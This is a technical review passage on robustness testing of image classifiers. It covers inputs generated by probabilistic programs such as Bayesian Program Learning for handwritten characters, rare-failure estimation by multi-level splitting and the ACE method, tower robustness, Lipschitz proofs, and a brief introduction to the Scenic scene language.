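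The result is also limited because people drew the characters with a mouse. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) describes Omniglot's characters as drawn online and not natural-looking, and notes that nobody intended the collection to be realistic. The 52% is good evidence that BPL imitates people drawing with a mouse, but it is not much evidence about writing in ink on paper.

### The program as an input distribution

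Li and colleagues write a probabilistic program as

$$I := G(\phi, R, \psi)$$

where ψ is the class label, φ holds the numbers that define the random choices, R is the structure of the program (which choices it makes and how they depend on each other), and I is the image. This R is not the robustness risk. In BAR, the program for drawing bars, ψ is "upright" or "flat", φ includes the limits of 5 and 9 pixels for the length, and R includes the rule that the thickness depends on the length.

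An expert writes R, and examples determine φ. Given a set M of labelled images, Li and colleagues choose

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\phi} \prod_{m \in M} P(\phi \mid I_m, \psi_m)$$

If no value of φ is favoured in advance, this selects the φ that makes the program most likely to produce the examples. Suppose BAR drew its tilts from a normal distribution, and three real upright bars had tilts of −12, 3 and 9 degrees. The best fit would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8.8 degrees. If BAR kept its uniform range instead, the best fit would run from −12 to 9 degrees, the narrowest range that contains all three examples. The program would then never draw a bar tilted 10 degrees to the right. The expert's choice of distribution therefore still affects the region after fitting.

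Lake and colleagues fitted BPL in pieces instead of solving one such equation. They counted strokes and sorted movements directly from the recordings. To measure the pen's variation, they fitted about 1,600 recipes to 800 images, refitted them to other drawings of the same characters, and recorded how much the numbers changed. They removed outliers before calculating the spread, so BPL's drawings probably vary less than people's do. The unusual drawings it underrepresents could easily be the ones a classifier gets wrong.

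BPL also sets no hard limit on which images it can draw. Its control points follow normal distributions, which have no largest value, and with the pixel noise switched on, every possible black-and-white image has some probability under every label. A worst-case guarantee over everything BPL could draw would therefore cover all the speckle again. Only a statistical guarantee makes sense for BPL, whereas BAR's limits make a worst-case guarantee possible in principle.

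### Three definitions of failure

To calculate the robustness risk, one has to decide what counts as a failure within the norm ball. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x, c(x) the correct answer, and x′ any image within the radius r of x. Li and colleagues list three checks from earlier work:

$$m_0: f(x') = c(x') \qquad m_1: f(x') = c(x) \qquad m_2: f(x') = f(x)$$

The first requires the correct answer at the new point, the second requires the original's correct answer, and the third requires only the same answer that the network gave for the original. An image x passes a check if every x′ in its ball satisfies it. The checks can disagree:

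| Situation in the ball around x | m₀ | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is right at x but changes its answer nearby, while the correct answer stays the same | fail | fail | fail |
| The network is wrong at x and gives the same wrong answer everywhere | fail | fail | pass |
| The correct answer changes nearby, but the network keeps the original's | fail | pass | pass |
| The correct answer changes nearby, and the network changes with it | pass | fail | fail |

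The third row describes the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested, which kept the same label when changes turned one digit into another. The last row describes a perfect classifier near a true class border, which fails two of the three checks.

The choice also depends on what one can measure. Checking m₀ requires a correct label for every x′, which nobody has. Checking m₁ requires a label only for the original, and the program supplies it because it started from one. Checking m₂ requires no correct labels, and Li and colleagues chose it for their main experiment. A network that gave the same answer for every image would pass m₂, so passing means little unless the network's ordinary accuracy is also known.

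### Misclassified inputs and inputs near the border

The risk under m₁ splits neatly in two. If the network misclassifies x, then x fails the check immediately, because x belongs to its own ball. The probability of this is the classification risk, R<sub>c</sub>, which is just the ordinary error rate. If the network classifies x correctly, x fails only when some image within distance r gets a different answer, which means that the network's decision border passes through the ball. The probability of this second case is the boundary risk, R<sub>b</sub>. No image belongs to both cases, so

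$$R_{rob}(m_1) = R_c + R_b$$

Suppose a program draws 1,000 characters. The network misclassifies 40 of them, and another 60 are classified correctly but lie within r of the network's border. Then R<sub>c</sub> is 4%, R<sub>b</sub> is 6%, and the robustness risk is 10%. The two parts may have different remedies. More training data might reduce R<sub>c</sub>, while reducing R<sub>b</sub> requires moving the border away from characters the network already classifies correctly.

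Under m₂, a misclassified character fails only if it is near the network's border. If 25 of the 40 are, the risk is (60 + 25)/1,000, or 8.5%. This risk can never exceed the 10% under m₁. As the radius grows, more of the misclassified characters count as near the border, and the two figures get closer.

The first check adds a third group, which consists of characters that the network classifies correctly and that lie far from its own border but close to a true one. Li and colleagues call their probability the ground truth boundary risk, R<sub>gb</sub>. If there are 10 such characters, the formula gives

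$$R_{rob}(m_0) \approx R_c + R_b + R_{gb} = 4\% + 6\% + 1\% = 11\%$$

This formula is only approximate, since a character near both borders may not be a failure. Li and colleagues say the error is negligible if the neighbourhoods of the two borders are independent. But training on labelled examples is meant to bring a network's borders close to the true ones, so independence seems a poor assumption for a good classifier. A perfect classifier's borders coincide with the true ones and its risk under m₀ is zero, but if 5% of the characters lay near those borders, the formula would still give 5%.

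The same calculation gives the best result a network could achieve. If no drawn character lies near either kind of border, the risk falls to the error rate under m₀ and m₁, and to zero under m₂. Li and colleagues use these values as the target and allow a small additional error. The target is fair only if the program avoids drawing characters near the true borders.

### The case for a program

Li and colleagues reject uniform sampling because it mostly yields meaningless images. They also reject using the network's own decision regions, partly because these can cross true class borders. The regions extend up to the network's own border, and the position of that border would therefore strongly influence the measured risk. Retraining the network would also change the regions, so two networks would be tested on different inputs, whereas a program draws the same characters for every network.

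Li and colleagues also favor probabilistic programs because, according to work they cite in cognitive science, these programs capture causes and parts much as people do. They also say that experts can build their knowledge into the choice of variables and the relations between them. In BPL, someone who knows about handwriting can judge whether the 50% probability that a stroke begins along an earlier one is plausible, a check that a uniform distribution over pixels doesn't allow.

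Critics have challenged this built-in knowledge as a theory of human learning. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, call BPL's strong assumptions controversial and list several critical commentaries. The dispute matters less to an engineer who wants to define a set of characters, because the program doesn't need to learn as a child does, and explicit assumptions are easier to check.

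But some of the assumptions leave out real handwriting. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that BPL has no explicit knowledge of symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts such as the crossbar that some people add to a 7. A program fitted to a plain 7 will never add the bar. BPL also rescales and shifts whole characters but does not rotate them, so a robustness figure based on it would provide very little evidence of how a classifier handles a tilted page.

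### The distance from the true borders

Li and colleagues write that the distribution of an "ideal" probabilistic program is far enough from the true class borders, but they don't measure that distance for BPL. BAR keeps its bars 25 degrees away from the border by design, whereas BPL has no rule that keeps one character away from another. For example, the joint in the sideways T can slide along the vertical line. If it slid all the way to the top, the drawing would look like a Greek capital gamma (Γ) but would still be labeled as the sideways T.

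Some classes in Omniglot overlap even without any variation. The collection includes both the Latin and Greek alphabets, and a handwritten Latin o looks the same as a Greek omicron. If both are classes, the distance between them is zero, and people could not agree on a correct answer from the image alone.

Within one alphabet, the closest thing to a measurement of ambiguity is how often people misidentify characters. Lake and colleagues showed 40 people a character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. They chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, while BPL had an error rate of 3.3%. The 2019 progress report treats the human figure as an upper limit, because people answered quickly and were not rewarded for accuracy. Some of their errors were surely careless, but others may have occurred because the drawings were ambiguous.

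A few ambiguous drawings could distort the result. Suppose 2% of the program's drawings could equally well be either of two characters. The best possible classifier would get about half of them wrong, which adds about one percentage point to R<sub>c</sub>. It would get the other half right, but they would very probably be close to its border, which adds about another point to R<sub>b</sub>. These drawings alone would therefore give the classifier a robustness risk of about 2% under m₁ and also under m₂, although the target is zero.

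A fairly cheap experiment could show how much of the measured risk comes from the program rather than the network. Researchers could show people a few thousand of the program's drawings, ask which character each one represents, and count the disagreements. Tramèr and colleagues ran a similar test on altered digits with 40 people.

### A norm ball around every drawing

The program generates only the original drawings. Li and colleagues still place a norm ball around each one, which limits the maximum change in any pixel to a radius such as 0.05 or 0.1. The resulting region therefore combines pen-like variation in a character's shape with independent changes to each pixel, which a pen would not produce.

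At these radii, the ball is unlikely to change what a clear drawing shows. If ink has the value 1 and paper 0, a radius of 0.1 leaves solid ink at 0.9 or more and blank paper at 0.1 or less. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for choosing the radius arbitrarily and for checking only one small neighbourhood, when a real attacker is not confined to it. Their own method does not depend on particular test images, but its radius is just as arbitrary, and an attacker could still use changes that neither the pen nor the ball allows.

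With a radius of zero, the ball would contain only the drawing, and the risk under m₁ would be the classifier's error rate on the program's output. This would test only natural variation. A larger radius also tests small, deliberate changes to the pixels, and a single figure for both can make it unclear which one causes the failures.

### Fifty classes or 1,623

Li and colleagues say their generator produces characters "in 50 classes, the same as the Omniglot dataset". Omniglot has 50 alphabets, but its classes are normally its 1,623 characters. *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019) describes the alphabets as having 14 to 55 characters each. If each alphabet were a class, the correct label for a drawing of β would be "Greek", and a single class would contain many unrelated shapes.

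The classifier does not fit the description either, because it has no fixed list of 50 labels. Li and colleagues used DCN4, a network from *Decoder Choice Network for Meta-Learning* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2019) that learns new characters from very few examples. For each task, it receives one or five drawings of each of 5 or 20 characters, adapts to them, and then sorts further drawings among those characters only. Liu and colleagues used 1,200 characters for training and the other 423 for evaluation.

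The most likely explanation is that someone confused alphabets with characters. The experiment may instead have used 50 selected characters, as Lake's group did for the drawing test, but then "the same as the Omniglot dataset" would be wrong. Li and colleagues don't say which example drawings DCN4 received or how many characters it had to choose from.

Telling 5 characters apart is easier than telling 20 apart, and the mix of alphabets also affects the difficulty. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes tasks that mix alphabets as simpler because their characters are easier to distinguish. In the 2019 progress report, a standard network had an error rate of 6.0% when all the characters came from one alphabet and 4.0% when they came from different ones, though the two tests also differed in their training data. A reader needs to know the task to tell which decision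 boundaries the robustness figures refer to.

### A successor, and the lack of programs for other inputs

BPL mostly generates each stroke without regard to the shapes of the earlier ones. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, argue that characters invented this way lack the complexity of real ones. Lake's group had noticed that new strokes could overlap old ones unnaturally, which is part of this problem. For the test with entirely new characters, they generated 4,000 with BPL and selected 200 whose overlap and coverage better matched real writing. The 57% in the table therefore comes from the selected characters.

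Feinman and Lake kept BPL's sequence of steps but replaced its tables of frequencies with three neural networks. The first uses the strokes so far to determine where the next one begins, the second draws it, and the third determines whether the character is finished. Each new stroke can depend on everything already drawn. The variation between drawings of the same character still comes from random noise, which Feinman and Lake call much too simple.

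The new program generates characters that look more like real ones, but its strokes sometimes join sloppily. Its error rate on the 20-character recognition test was 5.7%, compared with BPL's 3.3%. Feinman and Lake left tests with human judges for later. The change also has a drawback for defining a region, because an expert can no longer read the assumptions from a table. Li and colleagues cite both papers for their generator but call it BPL, so it is not entirely clear which program drew their characters.

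Both programs depend on unusually good information about how their inputs are made. People know how a pen makes a letter, and Omniglot contains recordings of the pen movements behind more than 32,000 drawings. No such recording exists for a photograph of a tumour or a street. Lake and colleagues suggest extending the approach to gestures, spoken words, tools and vehicles, and report an early model for spoken words that leaves out how the mouth produces them. Feinman and Lake outline a version for three-dimensional objects. These are proposals or prototypes, and nobody has tested them as a source of inputs for robustness claims as thoroughly as judges tested BPL's characters.

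Later work has focused more on measuring global robustness than on writing such programs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* works out how many sampled inputs are enough for a desired level of certainty. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, compare competing definitions of robustness and find no agreement on which one is right. They ask which image counts as adversarial when a misclassified image has a correctly classified neighbour. Under m₁, the failure belongs to the original image, while m₂ records only that the two classifications differ.

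Mu and Lim also object to defining an input as robust when the share of failures around it is below some tolerance, because the tolerance is another number to justify. Li and colleagues use such a tolerance and set it as low as one failure in 10<sup>15</sup>.

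## Handwritten characters: measuring very rare failures

A program that draws characters, such as the one from Bayesian Program Learning, can generate unlimited test inputs, so plain sampling can estimate how often a classifier fails on its output. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating this failure rate to within 0.01 (one percentage point) at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 characters. Li and colleagues drew at most 800 per run in their main experiment, enough to estimate the rate only to within 0.048. If 95% of 800 characters passed, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%.

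Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in one failure rate, but Li and colleagues plot a curve of failure rates, with a stricter or looser definition of failure at each point. The curve needs no extra characters, because a related inequality bounds the error at every point of a cumulative curve at once with the same number of samples. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, uses this inequality. In one of its examples, an error of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence takes 3,800,452 samples.

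All these counts assume that someone can tell whether a drawn character fails. For very small failure rates, checking the characters takes far more work than drawing them.

### Failures too rare to sample

Under the strict definition of robustness risk, a single failing image anywhere in the norm ball makes the character a failure. Li and colleagues relax this. They consider the share p(x) of the ball around x that fails, and count the character as robust if the share is no larger than a threshold t. The cumulative robustness function R(t) is the probability that a drawn character passes:

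$$p(x) = \Pr_{x' \text{ uniform in the ball}}[\,x' \text{ fails}\,] \qquad\qquad R(t) = \Pr_{x\sim D}[\,p(x) \le t\,]$$

The curve rises with t because a larger threshold allows more failures. Li and colleagues justify the tolerance by pointing to defences that add random noise to the input. They expect these defences to withstand attacks when failures are rare enough.

Suppose that one image in 10<sup>10</sup> fails. The plain-sampling baseline checks 100,000 random images per character, so it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing a failure. If it sees none, that is weak evidence of such a low rate, because n draws without a failure only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 10<sup>−10</sup> takes 30 billion draws, and measuring the rate takes even more. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives an engineering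 rule of thumb that estimating a failure rate of 10<sup>−r</sup> with an error of 10% requires 10<sup>r+2</sup> samples, which is 10<sup>12</sup> here. The baseline classified 2.5 million images in 7,357 seconds. At that speed, testing one character with 10<sup>12</sup> images would take about 93 years.

Even for a threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup>, 100,000 draws are too few to give a reliable result. In 41% of runs, a character with twice the permitted failure rate produces at most one failure and so passes.

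### Splitting one rare event into ten common ones

Multi-level splitting avoids waiting for a failure by using near misses. It needs a number that says how close an image is to failing, and the network's scores provide one. If i is the label the network gave the original character, the margin of a changed image x′ is

$$h(x') = \max_{j \ne i}\, y_j(x') - y_i(x')$$

where y<sub>j</sub> is the score for label j. A margin of −12 means that the original label leads by 12 points. Once the margin rises above 0, another label has won and the image is a failure.

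The method starts with 200 random images from the ball, keeps the worst 20 by margin, and uses the lowest margin among them as a cut-off. About a tenth of the ball lies above this cut-off. The method then copies the 20 images at random to get back to 200, and makes small random changes to the pixels of each copy so that the copies differ. After each change, the new image replaces the old one if it is still in the ball and above the cut-off; otherwise the old one stays. (This is a simple case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a set that is hard to sample directly.) The 200 images now represent the worst tenth of the ball, and the worst 20 of them represent about the worst hundredth.

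Here is an invented run for a character with an average margin of −12.7 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Round | Cut-off | Share of the current images above it | Estimated share of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.1 | 20 of 200 | 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| 2 | −8.0 | 20 of 200 | 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| 3 | −6.5 | 20 of 200 | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | −0.7 | 20 of 200 | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
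| 10 | 0 | 24 of 200 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |

In the last round, more than 20 images are already failures, so the method stops and multiplies all the shares together. With ten moves per image in each round, the run classifies roughly 20,000 images instead of 10<sup>12</sup>.

Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951, in work on particle transmission. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) took a later version, which sets the cut-offs as it goes, and adapted it to neural networks. The method needed an added stopping rule because the cut-offs keep moving towards 0 forever if a ball contains no failures. It now stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

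They tested it on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 properties, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of them have counterexamples and the other 328 have none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, taking about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10<sup>10</sup> draws took about three minutes per property and missed the counterexamples for eight of the properties where they are rarest. A positive estimate comes with a failing input, which proves that a counterexample exists, but an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that failures are absent or extremely rare.

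A failure rate can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier's failure rate as it was trained, using another group's method, to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. The rate fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, robustness began to worsen again after about 20 passes through the training data.

### How accurate a splitting run is

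Splitting is unbiased in theory if the images at each level are a perfect random sample of everything above the cut-off and the margin varies continuously. Even then, in a single run, a share of one tenth estimated from 200 independent images has a standard error of about 21% of its value. Over ten rounds these errors combine to about 67%, so an estimate of 10<sup>−10</sup> could easily be wrong by a factor of two. This hardly matters for a curve whose thresholds are five powers of ten apart.

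The copies may cause more trouble. They start as duplicates of 20 images, and too few moves leave them bunched together. Webb and colleagues needed 250 moves per level for acceptable accuracy on digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, and 1,000 for high accuracy. Li and colleagues used 10 moves for characters with the same number of pixels. Their classifier and radius may require fewer moves, and they adjusted the size of the moves during the run, as Webb and colleagues did, but they do not report checking whether 10 was enough.

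Structural engineers use much the same method, which they call subset simulation, to estimate the chance of collapse, and they have the same concern about it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate substantially inaccurate. *SCARCE* (2026) tested subset simulation on misclassified digits and found that it systematically overestimated how often failures occur, even with tuned settings. The paper's own method, which uses data to learn where failures occur, reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500. If Li and colleagues' runs had the same bias, their classifier would be more robust than they report.

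### A prediction for most of the characters

One splitting run took Li and colleagues about 104 seconds, so running it on 800 characters would take about 23 hours. Their algorithm, ACE, runs splitting on only a few characters and predicts the results for the rest.

It begins with a cheap guess. For every character, ACE classifies 200 random images from the ball and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their margins. If the margins followed a normal distribution, the failing share would be

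$$p \approx \Pr[\,Z > -\mu/\sigma\,]$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. For the character in the table, μ is −12.7 and σ is 2, so failure lies 6.35 standard deviations from the mean and p is about 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

There is a reason to expect roughly normal margins. In a small ball, the margin changes almost linearly, so its total change is close to a weighted sum of 784 independent pixel changes:

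$$h(x') - h(x) \approx \sum_{k} \Delta_k \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_k}$$

By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal if it isn't dominated by a few pixels. Li and colleagues found that the approximation improves as the radius shrinks.

But the theorem describes the middle of the distribution best, and the failures are at the far end. Suppose that only ten pixels affected the margin, all equally. Even with all ten at their limits, the margin could rise by no more than 5.5 standard deviations, so the character in the table could never fail. The formula would still give it a failure rate of 10<sup>−10</sup>. In a real network the margin is also nonlinear, which could push the error either way. The same problem appears in a slope-engineering paper, *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), at a failure rate a trillion times higher than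 those ACE extrapolates to. A curve fitted to the bulk of the sample put the probability of a landslip at 2.4 in 1,000, 2.7 times the more precise estimate.

The guess is also sensitive to σ. An estimate of σ from 200 images is typically wrong by about 5%, and raising σ from 2 to 2.1 makes the calculated failure rate nearly seven times as large.

ACE therefore calibrates the guesses. It runs splitting on a random subset of the characters, say 60, and fits a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale:

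$$\log p_{\text{splitting}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{normal}} + \text{error}$$

Suppose, in powers of ten, that β<sub>0</sub> is −0.5 and β<sub>1</sub> is 1.1. A character with a guess of 10<sup>−9</sup> then gets a prediction of 10<sup>−10.4</sup>. If the prediction is uncertain by half a power of ten, the character has a 79% chance of being below the threshold of 10<sup>−10</sup>, so it counts as 0.79 of a robust character. ACE averages these numbers over all the characters to get R(t), and repeats this for each t to draw the curve.

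### The results for one classifier

The classifier was DCN4, with weights supplied by its developers, and a failure was any change from the label it gave the original character. Li and colleagues ran each setting 30 times on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The table gives the average percentage of robust characters, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

| Method | Characters | Splitting runs | Seconds | t = 10<sup>−5</sup> | t = 10<sup>−10</sup> | t = 10<sup>−15</sup> |
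|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | none | 7,357 | 96.7 (4.5) | no failures found | no failures found |
| Splitting only | 70 | 70 | 7,262 | 94.9 (2.7) | 87.6 (3.5) | 76.4 (4.7) |
| ACE | 100 | 20 | 2,173 | 95.2 (2.4) | 86.7 (4.4) | 74.0 (6.7) |
| ACE | 100 | 60 | 6,512 | 95.3 (2.1) | 88.7 (3.2) | 76.1 (5.0) |
| ACE | 800 | 60 | 6,878 | 95.0 (0.4) | 86.4 (0.9) | 73.5 (2.8) |

Going from 100 to 800 characters with the same number of splitting runs added only 366 seconds, or about half a second per additional character. ACE saves time because each predicted character takes roughly 1/200 as long as a splitting run.

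In the last row, 5% of the characters have a failing share above 10<sup>−5</sup>, 8.6% have one between 10<sup>−10</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, and 12.9% have one between 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−10</sup>. Many of the failures are therefore so rare that plain sampling would almost never find them. The percentage of robust characters is still falling at the smallest threshold, so it could be well below 73.5% under the strict definition, which allows no failures.

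Li and colleagues do not state the radius for this table, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the methods. Their other experiments use radii of 0.05 and 0.1. They also plot separate curves for ten character classes at several radii, so a developer can check whether a class meets a required percentage at a chosen threshold.

The splitting runs also produce failing images, which Li and colleagues propose using to train the network further. These images come from rare parts of the ball that plain sampling would miss, so training on them may be the most practical use of the method. It works even if the estimated rates are somewhat wrong.

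### Whether the guarantee survives the regression

Li and colleagues promise "solid guarantees", meaning statistical guarantees like the one Hoeffding's inequality provides for plain sampling, where each character is drawn independently and checked correctly. ACE meets the first condition but not the second. With 60 splitting runs and 800 characters, it predicts 740 of the results from the same fitted line. If that line is wrong, the predictions for any additional characters will repeat the error.

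The total error thus has two parts, one from drawing a sample of 800 characters and one from misjudging characters. Hoeffding's inequality limits the first to 4.8 points at 95% confidence, but the method sets no limit on the second. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) derives a bound for a similar case, in which a fitted formula replaces a computationally demanding simulation. The bound has one term for sampling error and another for the formula's errors near the boundary of failure. A guarantee for ACE would need a similar term for misjudged characters.

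The results give some reason to doubt Li and colleagues' claim that all three methods are unbiased, and so their conclusion that the one with the smallest standard deviation should be the most accurate. At 10<sup>−15</sup>, splitting alone gives 76.4%, while ACE gives 76.1% when it predicts 40 of 100 characters and 73.5% when it predicts 740 of 800. If the 30 runs of each were independent, the difference between splitting and ACE with 800 characters is nearly three times its standard error. At 10<sup>−5</sup> the methods agree almost exactly. The regression therefore seems to lower the figure at the smallest threshold by about three points, which is an error on the safe side if splitting is right.

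The scatter plots of predicted and measured rates also show that the predictions fit well overall and improve with calibration, but that the points with very small rates stray from the line. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the plot's logarithmic scale. But R(t) compares rates with thresholds that are powers of ten apart, so an error visible on this scale can move a character across a threshold. The plots also use splitting estimates in place of the true rates, which would take too long to measure.

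A developer who wanted a guarantee could apply Hoeffding's inequality to only the 70 characters that have splitting runs, but the error would be 16 points. It would be better to set aside another 60 random characters, run splitting on them, and compare the verdicts with ACE's predictions. If all 60 agreed, fewer than 5% of the predictions would be wrong, at 95% confidence. Adding that 5% to the 4.8 points gives a total error of just under 10 points, with 90% confidence that both bounds hold. The check would take less than two extra hours of computing, but the guarantee would still depend on the splitting runs being right.

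### One average instead of stacked thresholds

Stated in full, the result for 800 characters has three layers of probability. With some confidence, the probability is about 86.4% that a random character has a probability of at most 10<sup>−10</sup> of failing after a random change. Mu and Lim argue that claims of this kind have become too confusing to compare, partly because a developer can improve the score by choosing more lenient thresholds. They propose a single number, tower robustness. Draw a character x with its correct label y, draw a random image x′ from the ball around it, and ask how likely the network is to classify x′ correctly:

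$$T = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{x' \text{ in the ball}}[\,f(x') = y\,]\Big]$$

The name comes from the tower law, which says that averaging the averages of all the balls gives the overall average. The radius is the only parameter left to choose. The number is also easy to estimate, because one random image per character is enough. About 18,400 such images give an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

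Mu and Lim also show how to convert existing results. Suppose that a test declares a share P of the inputs to have a failing share of at most κ, and the test is wrong with probability at most α. Then

$$T > (1-\kappa)\,\frac{P-\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

With P at 95%, the guaranteed score is 70% when κ and α are both 0.1, and 92% when both are 0.01. Stricter settings can now raise the guaranteed score, provided P doesn't fall too much. Among six training methods on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the best guaranteed score was just over 90.6% and the second best was slightly above 80%. The formula gives at most 74% at the default settings of 0.1, so these figures must come from the stricter settings also tested.

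However, rare failures barely affect an average. Suppose one classifier fails on a millionth of every ball and another never fails. Their tower robustness differs by 0.0001 percentage points, while R(10<sup>−10</sup>) is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. If the input changes come from random sensor noise, the difference between the classifiers is negligible and tower robustness is the more useful measure.

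Neither number is very informative about robustness to a deliberate attacker. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more in that case than how common failures are, and that their method can miss failures rarer than its minimum. At a radius of 0.05, even if each pixel can only take 13 storable values, the ball around a 28-by-28 image contains about 10<sup>873</sup> images. If a fraction of 10<sup>−15</sup> of them fail, there are still about 10<sup>858</sup> failures that an attacker could find. The smallest thresholds in the table would therefore matter mainly for the noise-adding defences that Li and colleagues mention but did not test on DCN4.

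### Searching a program for borderline inputs

Splitting makes random changes to pixels, and the same method can change the random choices inside a program. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses such changes to find inputs on which a classifier has a chosen confidence, for example 50% for each of two labels. The paper's program draws a triangle on top of a rectangle. It tosses a coin to choose between a rocket, with a rectangle about 10 units wide, and a house, with one about 30 units wide. It then samples the exact width and the two heights from normal distributions.

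The search changes these three numbers slightly at each step, favouring steps that bring the classifier's confidence closer to the target. An exact match would have probability zero, so a tolerance setting determines how close the confidence must be. The search also favours numbers that the program itself would often draw, which keeps it among pictures the program could plausibly produce. An ordinary attack on the pixels lacks this constraint and can reach pictures the program would be unlikely to produce.

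The classifier's average confidence on the pictures found was 51.0%, against a target of 50%. Most of these pictures had proportions between those of a house and a rocket, or an extreme value such as a very low rectangle. Random draws from the program produced far fewer such pictures. Booth and colleagues then added a random circle to the pictures. The classifier had never seen circles in training. Its average confidence fell by 1.6% on clear rockets, and rose by 1.1% on clear houses and 4.9% on ambiguous pictures.

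Booth and colleagues also searched for ambiguous digits using two trained image generators in place of a hand-written program. One was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. It tended to produce faint digits laid over one another. The other was a generative adversarial network, which learns to generate images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. Its images were sharper, but each search produced fewer than ten distinct ones. They attributed this to the classifier being very confident about almost every image this generator produced.

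The search finds examples but does not measure a failure rate, and most of the examples are not failures. A picture halfway between a house and a rocket has no agreed label, so a classifier is right to be unsure about it. The search could be more useful as a test of the input distribution. If it easily found drawings from the character program that people cannot identify, the program would be generating inputs too close to the true class boundaries.

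### Proofs over generator and classifier together

Splitting and regression treat the network as a black box and only look at its scores. Another approach is to analyse the generator and the classifier as one program and prove something about it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the property to prove. Draw two inputs x and x′ from the same distribution D, which may itself be a probabilistic program. If they are within a distance r of each other, the network's outputs should very probably be close as well:

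$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\,\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le k\,\|x-x'\| \;\Big|\; \|x-x'\| \le r\,\Big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The number k limits how much the network can amplify a difference between inputs. Both images come from the program, so neither contains the pixel noise added in Li and colleagues' region. The definition does not account for attackers and, according to the paper, is meant for settings without them. The paper's algorithm had not been implemented.

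A year later, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, wrote and tested part of a different algorithm. Their program draws 100 random numbers, feeds them to a trained generator, and passes the resulting image to the classifier. The analysis takes a small range for each of the 100 numbers, and these ranges together form a box. It calculates lower and upper bounds for each pixel the generator could produce from that box, then an upper limit on k for all images within those bounds. If the images are all close together and k is small enough, the probability of the box counts towards the proof. Adding up the probabilities of enough boxes would prove the property without sampling error.

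In the tests, the bounds quickly became too loose as the boxes grew. For digits, a box that extends 0.00001 either way from a random centre gave limits on k between 10.7 and 17.5. At 0.001 the limit was 115.4 every time, and it was the same at 0.1. By then the pixel bounds included every possible image, even speckle, so the generator no longer restricted anything. For a larger classifier of colour photographs, the limit was above 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> even for the smallest boxes, which is too high to be a practical restriction.

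Smaller boxes give better limits but contain almost none of the distribution. In 100 dimensions, a box that extends 0.00001 either way in each dimension has a probability of less than 10<sup>−500</sup>, so no computer could check enough of them. Mangal and colleagues sketch the search for boxes but leave open how to choose them. They suggest tighter ways of tracking the possible values through the classifier, but warn that using shapes more precise than boxes for the generator would make the probabilities much harder to calculate.

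## Cars on the road: a program that lays out scenes

The program that draws handwritten characters does everything from choosing the strokes to setting the pixels. Nobody could write such a program for a photograph of a street, because its pixels depend on paint, glass, shadows and weather. But driving simulators and video games already turn lists of objects into pictures, so an author only has to write a program that decides what is in the scene. Seshia and colleagues had asked for this same division between a space of scenes and a rendering process.

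Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced a language for such programs in *Scenic*, and Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended it to moving traffic in a longer paper with the same main title. Seshia is an author of both. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Each scene is a list of objects with positions, headings and other properties, plus settings such as the weather. If a program placed a dozen cars uniformly at random, many would face sideways or overlap, and the scene would be as unrealistic as an image of random speckle.

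### Seven lines of Scenic

This short program uses the language's main features:

```
1  param weather = Uniform('EXTRASUNNY', 'RAIN')
2  param time = Range(6, 18) * 60
3  ego = Car
4  other = Car offset by (Range(-5, 5), Range(10, 25)),
5          with viewAngle 30 deg
6  require (distance to other) <= 20
7  require[0.5] other can see ego
```

Line 1 picks sun or rain with equal probability, and line 2 picks a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., expressed in minutes after midnight. Line 3 creates "ego", the car that carries the camera. The line gives no position, so Scenic follows its defaults for cars and places ego at a uniformly random point on the map's roads, facing the direction of traffic there.

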